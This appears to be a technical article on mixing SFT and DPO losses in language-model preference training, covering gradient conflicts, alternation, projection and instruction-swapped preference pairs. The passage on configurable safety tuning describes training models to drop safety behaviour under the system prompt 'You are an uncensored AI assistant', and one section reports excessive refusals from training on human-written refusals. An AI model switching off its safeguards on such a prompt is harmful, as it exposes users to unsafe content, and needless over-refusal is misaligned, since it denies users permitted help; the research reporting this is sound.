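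Sampling both responses from the policy avoids most of this. Both then share the policy's tendencies, which largely cancel in the contrast, and an SFT term only reinforces a style the model already has. The rejected response also starts out fairly probable, so DPO corrects mistakes the policy actually makes, and the squeezing effect is weaker. This approach requires a round of generation and some way to grade the answers. If the policy never answers a prompt well, sampling won't produce a good chosen response. The pairs also become less representative of the policy's outputs as training changes it, which is why Pang, Yuan and colleagues sampled new ones for each round.

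Where new pairs are too expensive, developers can anchor the policy on text outside the pairs. One way is to add a KL penalty on responses that the policy samples during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

DPO derives from an objective that contains this penalty, but its loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset. If probability shifts to garbled text that appears in no pair, the DPO loss stays the same, but the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to sample that text. The penalty has little effect on a rejected response that DPO has already made rare, because the policy hardly ever samples it. Using the penalty slows training, because the model has to generate text throughout.

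A cheaper version turns the KL divergence round. The reference model writes responses to a range of prompts once, before training. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last term is an ordinary SFT loss on the model's own earlier outputs. Its gradient averages to zero at the start of training, because the policy still matches the model that generated the text, and becomes nonzero on average only once the policy drifts. An SFT loss on chosen responses usually has a nonzero average gradient from the first step.

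This anchor preserves the reference model's behaviour, including its faults. If the reference model often wrote text like the rejected responses, the anchor will help keep such text likely. Using prompts from outside the preference data should reduce this problem. The argument for both anchors is mathematical, and how much they help in practice depends on the prompts and the weight.

### Alternating between the losses

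Developers can also run SFT on a separate dataset alongside DPO. The SFT gradient then comes from different prompts, so it is less likely to oppose the contrast on any particular pair. But using both losses at every step takes a lot of compute, because the SFT examples need their own forward and backward pass.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, propose two ways to take turns:

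- **ALRIGHT** makes a random choice at each step. With probability λ it takes a DPO step, and otherwise an SFT step.
- **MAXRIGHT** estimates how far each loss is from the best value it could reach, weights the two distances by λ and 1 − λ, and takes a step on whichever is larger.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, trained on human comparisons from HH-RLHF and, for SFT, on instruction data written by GPT-4. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' responses with those in the preference dataset. The ranges cover three settings of the balance between the losses.

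| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57% to 66% | 72.7% to 73.2% |
| Both losses at every step | 82% to 88% | 72.3% to 73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 86% to 88% | 72.7% to 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 84% to 87% | 72.4% to 74.2% |

Alternating between the two losses worked about as well as computing both at every step, which took up to 58% longer than sequential training. But alternating saves little time when the SFT term uses the chosen responses themselves, because DPO has to compute their log-probabilities anyway.

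Alternating between the two losses does not remove the interference. On average, ALRIGHT minimises λ times the DPO loss plus 1 − λ times the SFT loss, which is equivalent to the combined loss with an SFT weight of (1 − λ)/λ. Fernando and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that ALRIGHT approaches the best compromise between the losses, but that compromise can still have a smaller margin than DPO alone reaches. MAXRIGHT adapts to progress by comparing loss values, but losses with similar values can have gradients of very different sizes. It also needs frequent comparisons. When the team compared the losses only every 1,000 steps, training swung back and forth between them.

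The poor result for separate stages does not necessarily contradict Gorbatovski and colleagues, who got their best scores that way. Fernando and colleagues' proof that sequential training can fail assumes that DPO comes first, so that the SFT stage overwrites the contrast. The proof does not cover running SFT first. Fernando and colleagues also wanted the model to stay good at the SFT data, which was not Gorbatovski and colleagues' goal.

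### Removing the conflict from the gradient

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, it is possible to remove just the opposing part. PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, does this whenever the cosine between two gradients is negative. It subtracts from each gradient its component along the other:

$$g_{\text{SFT}}' = g_{\text{SFT}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{SFT}},\, g_{\text{DPO}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{DPO}}\rVert^2}\; g_{\text{DPO}}$$

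and likewise for the DPO gradient. The two-gradient example shows the effect, in units of each loss's step size.

| Step | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| SFT, projected | +0.95 | +0.95 | 0 |
| DPO | −0.2 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| DPO, projected | 0 | −0.81 | +0.81 |

After projection, the SFT step still raises the log-probability of the rejected response, but only as much as that of the chosen one, so it no longer narrows the gap between them. The DPO step no longer lowers the log-probability of the chosen response. Each loss keeps about 95% of its intended effect. The gap grows by 0.81, the same as with DPO-Positive when the chosen response's log-probability stays near its reference value.

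Projection needs a separate backward pass for each loss and memory for both gradients. It usually uses gradients averaged over a batch, so conflicts on individual pairs can remain. Adam then rescales the result, which can bring some of the conflict back.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, describe a case where projection doesn't help. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them, with two DPO losses. The gradients were almost at right angles, so PCGrad had little to remove. But in the 7-billion-parameter version, the image-generation gradient was about 14 times as long as the other and dominated the update. Rescaling the two losses seemed to help slightly, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Their experiment had no SFT loss, but the same reasoning applies to one. Projection only removes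 conflict between opposing gradients, so a difference in length has to be corrected by reweighting the losses.

### Sending only the hard pairs to SFT

MixDPO, described in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Pang, Yuan and colleagues cited earlier), applies only one of the two losses to each pair. It sorts pairs by the difference between the ratings of the two responses, then trains with DPO on those with clear differences, starting with the clearest. A final SFT stage uses only the chosen responses from pairs whose ratings differ by less than a threshold τ.

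This excludes from DPO the pairs that provide the least training signal. No loss term lowers the probability of the rejected response in those pairs, but that response was almost as good as the chosen one anyway.

With τ = 0.5, about 7,400 of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs went to SFT. For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The DPO baseline was another team's released model, so the two runs may differ in other ways.

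Sending more pairs to SFT quickly removed the gain. At τ = 1 the win rate was 6.5%, below plain DPO, and at τ = 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. The SFT stage comes last, and with enough data it erases what the model learned from DPO, as it did in Wang and colleagues' alternating runs. MixDPO is therefore suited to sending only a small share of pairs, the nearly tied ones, to SFT. A rating difference also doesn't measure how similar two texts are. Two near-identical maths solutions, one right and one wrong, can have very different ratings, in which case MixDPO would still train on them with DPO.

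### Which remedy for which symptom

| Symptom | Remedy to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses lose probability and outputs get worse | DPO-Positive, or Bounded-DPO if chosen responses should also rise | Little improvement over the reference, or weaker suppression of rejected responses |
| Both responses rise and the margin stalls | SFT as a separate first stage, or an SFT weight that shrinks with σ(−m) | Less protection for chosen responses late in training |
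| Both responses fall and odd text appears | N-DPO, or a KL penalty on sampled text | A slightly smaller margin, or slower training |
| Grammar or formatting breaks down | SLIME's floor under rejected tokens | Many settings to tune |
| The model takes on another writer's style and reasons worse | Pairs sampled from the policy | Generation and grading |
| Unrelated skills decline | SFT on separate data, preferably the model's own earlier outputs, in turn with DPO | Old faults may survive |
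| The two gradients have a clearly negative cosine | Gradient projection | A second backward pass and more memory |
| Many pairs are nearly tied | MixDPO with a low threshold | Lost contrast if too many pairs go to SFT |

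## How can instruction-following be taught through the contrast itself?

Many developers want a model whose preferences change with an instruction. This is often a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the model's tone, persona or strictness. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this controllability, and uses "alignment" for training towards one fixed preference. Chat models are often poor at controllability. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), they often keep their default assistant manner even when it conflicts with what the user wants.

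### What SFT can learn without the instruction

Suppose the same question comes with instruction A or instruction B, equally often. Response a obeys A and response b obeys B. SFT trains the model to produce a under A and b under B. The log-probabilities of these responses start at −40 and −41, so the average SFT loss starts at 40.5.

A policy that ignores the instruction can give a and b a probability of 50% each, which cuts the loss to ln 2, or 0.69. It can therefore achieve 98% of the possible reduction without reading the instruction. Removing the last 0.69 requires reading it, so SFT can eventually teach the policy to depend on the instruction. But with two equally frequent instructions, that part of the loss is at most 0.69 per response, however long the responses are.

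A model trained this way should therefore produce the desired behaviour more often under every instruction, including those that forbid it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, saw this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow system prompts that listed which kinds of risky content were allowed. They paired each request with four such prompts, so the same request could be acceptable under one and not another. They then built 122,000 preference pairs using an automatic scoring rule that penalised disallowed content most, failure to answer less, and allowed risks least. The control score in the table adds points for helpful responses that obey the system prompt and subtracts them for helpful responses that break it.

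| Training | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but disallowed | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.182 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.238 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.408 |

SFT doubled the share of helpful, allowed responses, but it also made disallowed ones more than eight times as common. DPO on the same data removed most of the disallowed responses and kept the gain in helpfulness.

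### Instruction-swapped pairs

The strictest version of this design uses the same two responses twice. Under A, a is the chosen response and b the rejected one. Under B, the labels are swapped. With the question left out of the notation, the two gaps are

$$G_A = \log\pi(a \mid A) - \log\pi(b \mid A), \qquad G_B = \log\pi(b \mid B) - \log\pi(a \mid B)$$

Any log-probability here can be split into three parts:

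$$\log\pi(y \mid I) = s(y) + t(I) + u(I, y)$$

The first part, s, is how probable the response is whatever the instruction. The second, t, is the effect of the instruction on both responses alike, and u is what depends on the combination. Adding the gaps gives

$$G_A + G_B = u(A,a) - u(A,b) + u(B,b) - u(B,a)$$

The t terms cancel within each gap, and the s terms cancel between the gaps because each response is chosen once and rejected once. A general preference for a over b, such as one due to a being shorter or better written, therefore contributes nothing to the sum.

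For example, suppose a and b have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 under A, and both have −41 under B. The gaps are 2 and 0, which sum to 2. The table shows three ways of changing these numbers. The DPO losses use the starting values as the reference, with β = 0.1.

| Change | Average SFT loss | Gap under A | Gap under B | Sum | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
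| Add 10 to all four values | 30.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Add 10 to a under both instructions | 35.5 | 12 | −10 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Add 1 to each chosen response, subtract 1 from each rejected one | 39.5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |

Adding 10 to every value lowers the SFT loss by 10 per response but leaves the sum at 2. Only the last change makes the model follow the instruction more closely, and it lowers the SFT loss by just 1.

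The DPO loss, by contrast, can average below 0.69 only if the model's preference depends on the instruction. If training changes a response's log-probability equally under both instructions, the two preference margins are some number k and its negative, and their average loss is at least 0.69. At the first step both pairs have equal weight, so a gradient step on the DPO loss moves in exactly the direction that increases the sum of the gaps fastest. If the model then starts to favour a regardless of the instruction, the pair in which b should win has the lower margin and gets more weight, which reduces that preference.

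Swapping should also make an SFT term less harmful, since an SFT step can narrow a gap only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one. In swapped pairs, the chosen and rejected sides contain the same two texts, so their combined gradients start at similar lengths if the instruction has little effect at first. The risk can return once training has made the rejected combinations improbable. This argument comes from the algebra, and the experiments below did not test it.

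### Why one side is not enough

If the pairs cover only one instruction, DPO has no such protection, and a policy can lower its loss by preferring response *a* under every instruction. *mDPO* (2024) describes a similar problem in models that answer questions about images, where standard DPO can teach a preference that ignores the image.

*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) compared DPO on one-sided pairs with DPO on swapped pairs. A model wrote an uncensored answer to each prompt, then criticised it and revised it into a safe one. Ordinary DPO used these pairs only with a system prompt asking for harmless answers. The swapped version added the same pairs with the preference reversed, under the system prompt "You are an uncensored AI assistant". The table shows the share of test answers that matched each system prompt.

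| Model | Training | Harmless prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | None | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| | DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| | DPO with swapped pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B | None | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| | DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | DPO with swapped pairs | 1.00 | 0.96 |

One-sided DPO almost erased the second behaviour, although its training data never included the uncensored prompt. The swapped pairs preserved both behaviours without requiring any new responses. But the test used the same two system prompts as training, so it measured whether the models could switch between two known modes, not whether they could follow new instructions.

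The successor method replaces the two modes with graded writing styles. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) wrote four rubrics for styles such as ornate or absurd prose. Stronger models wrote responses aimed at a low, moderate or extremely high score on a rubric, and summarised each target as a short system prompt. Two responses with different targets formed a swapped pair. Before training, five models with 4 to 24 billion parameters hit the requested score band 52–68% of the time. After one pass over 900 examples, they hit it 76–83% of the time. Gallego did not compare this with SFT alone on the same responses, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on the contrast.

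### Turning failures into swapped pairs

When an instruction has checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword, a response in which the model violates them can still be the chosen response under a different instruction. For example, a response with three bullet points fails a request for two but satisfies a request for three. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) therefore reverses whichever constraints a response violated. Any two responses that differ in their compliance can then each be chosen under their own version of the instruction.

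In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write a new prompt that the failed response would satisfy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain DPO on 1,443 ordinary pairs, with a corrected response chosen over a failed one, and 282 pairs with that preference reversed. They then measured margins per token on 146 held-out cases, under both the original prompt and the new one. The sums in the table are calculated from their margins.

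| Training data | Margin, original prompt | Margin, new prompt | Sum | Reward accuracy, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.541 | −0.349 | 0.192 | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs | 0.517 | −0.334 | 0.183 | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 pairs with mechanically reversed constraints | 0.213 | −0.057 | 0.156 | 32.9% |
| Plus 282 pairs with prompts written to fit | 0.293 | 0.011 | 0.304 | 62.3% |

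With ordinary pairs alone, the model learned to prefer the corrected response almost regardless of the prompt. Mechanically reversing the constraints weakened this general preference but didn't raise the sum. Only the prompts written to fit increased the part of the preference that depended on the instruction. The held-out prompts came from the same process as those training prompts, which favours this method, but the methods ranked in the same order on a second test set written by another model, Kimi-K2.6.

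The margin under the new prompt is still barely above zero, perhaps because ordinary pairs outnumbered reversed ones five to one. But raising the number of reversed pairs from about 20% to 30% of the ordinary pairs lowered the average score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, from 35.5 to 32.8.

The benefit also appeared in generated text. In the third turn of multilingual conversations, ordinary DPO lowered instruction-following from 69.5 to 66.1, while adding the reversed pairs raised it to 70.5. Ordinary DPO also made IFBench responses 3.7 times as long, compared with 1.6 times with the reversed pairs. When Wang, Lu and colleagues shuffled the new prompts among the reversed pairs as a control, the third-turn score was 68.3, so about half of the advantage over ordinary DPO did not require a prompt that matched the response.

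### Putting the sum into one loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, train on the sum directly. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the preference margins under the two instructions, their loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma(m_A + m_B)$$

Unlike DPO on two separate pairs, this loss is unaffected by a general preference for one response. Margins of +3 and −1 give the same loss as +1 and +1, 0.13, whereas the average DPO loss would be 0.68 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. Something other than the IOPO loss must therefore make both margins positive.

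To build the data, the team had a language model add, delete or revise constraints in an instruction so that the existing response no longer complied. The model then wrote a response to the changed instruction, and the team kept only responses that complied fully. The table gives strict accuracy on IFEval, whose prompts were not in the training data.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | IOPO |
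|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.3% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 78.2% |

The DPO runs in the table used one instruction per pair, with a deliberately worse response as the rejected one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran DPO on IOPO's own data, split into two pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. This improved results on some tests and worsened them on others, and IOPO still scored higher overall, so its loss seems to help beyond the effect of the data. IOPO needs about twice the memory of DPO because each example involves four combinations of instruction and response, and training took 34 hours instead of 26.

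### Looser forms of conditioning

Other methods condition on instructions without swapping responses. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the desired preferences into the prompt, then runs SFT and DPO on those prompts. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) uses many different system messages for the same user instruction.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) compares whole instruction-response pairs. A rater might judge that one summary suits its article better than another summary suits a different article. Training on these comparisons as well as ordinary ones beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. Extra data does not explain the gain on summaries, since a half-and-half mixture of the same total size still beat DPO by 4.2 points. But each response appears only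 with its own instruction, so preferences that apply whatever the instruction don't cancel out. The method probably teaches what a good answer looks like more than how answers should change with the instruction.

### Building and testing the pairs

The rejected response should be fluent and wrong only because it disobeys the instruction. A garbled response is too easy to distinguish from the chosen one, so the pair soon loses its weight in the DPO gradient. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes this argument and adds that vague instructions tend to produce such trivial failures.

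*VCIFBench* (2026), which covers questions about videos, makes better rejected responses in two ways. A model either answers the question with the constraints removed or edits the chosen response to break one constraint. People then revised the samples in which the second method had made only a superficial change. Breaking one constraint isolates the instruction well, but it makes the chosen and rejected responses nearly identical, and an SFT term is most likely to interfere on such pairs.

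Within each pair, both responses need exactly the same instruction and question, or the effect of the prompt on their log-probabilities won't cancel. Across the two pairs, only the instruction should change. If A always came with questions about cooking and B with questions about law, the model could learn to use the topic instead of the instruction. Putting both pairs in the same batch also makes sense, so that general preferences cancel within a single step.

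Tests should include instructions that were not used in training. Gallego's 2025 experiment used new writing tasks but kept the system prompts from training, so the models could have memorised what each prompt required. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected real system prompts and used 1,850 for training and another 14 for testing. Some of their test messages fit the system prompt and others conflict with it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues held out whole categories of risk, and found that disallowed responses rose from 5.2% under familiar system prompts to 8.0% under new ones.

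The sum can be positive even when the model fails under one instruction, as in the table row with gaps of 12 and −10. It is stricter to count a case as correct only if the model succeeds under both instructions. Wang, Lu and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on software function calls. The model produced the right call for both of two similar requests in 44% of cases after ordinary DPO and 49% with reversed pairs.

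### What swapped pairs cannot teach

Some preferences, such as for true statements over false ones, should hold under every instruction. Swapped pairs cancel these out, along with everything else that doesn't depend on the instruction. Developers therefore still need ordinary pairs to teach such preferences, and should not swap a response that would be bad under any instruction. Wang, Lu and colleagues excluded failures with factual errors, unsafe content or incoherent text, and ended up with reversed pairs for only 282 of 2,428 near misses.

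Swapped pairs don't directly prevent likelihood displacement either, because lowering all four log-probabilities equally leaves the sum unchanged. But training raises each response's probability under one instruction and lowers it under the other, which may limit the displacement. In the Qwen3 experiment, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed positive with the reversed pairs but became negative under ordinary DPO.

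The contrast also can't teach a response that the model almost never produces. Suppose that under B, the correct response b starts with a log-probability of −200 and the wrong response a with −40. With β = 0.1, raising b to −185 and lowering a to −55 gives a margin of 3 and a DPO loss of only 0.05. The pair now has little weight, but b is still 130 below a, and the model will practically never write it. The SFT loss on b would still be 185, so SFT would keep raising b's log-probability.

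Forcing the model towards improbable responses can also harm it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen refusals for DPO. Refusals written by people were improbable under the model, and training on them caused excessive refusals and severe forgetting. Training on the model's own refusals, obtained with a system prompt, taught it to refuse unsafe requests without those effects.

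If a model can produce the right behaviour with a hint or a stronger prompt, the preference pairs can come from its own outputs. Otherwise, SFT has to come first, to make the behaviour probable enough for DPO to teach the model to produce it when instructed.
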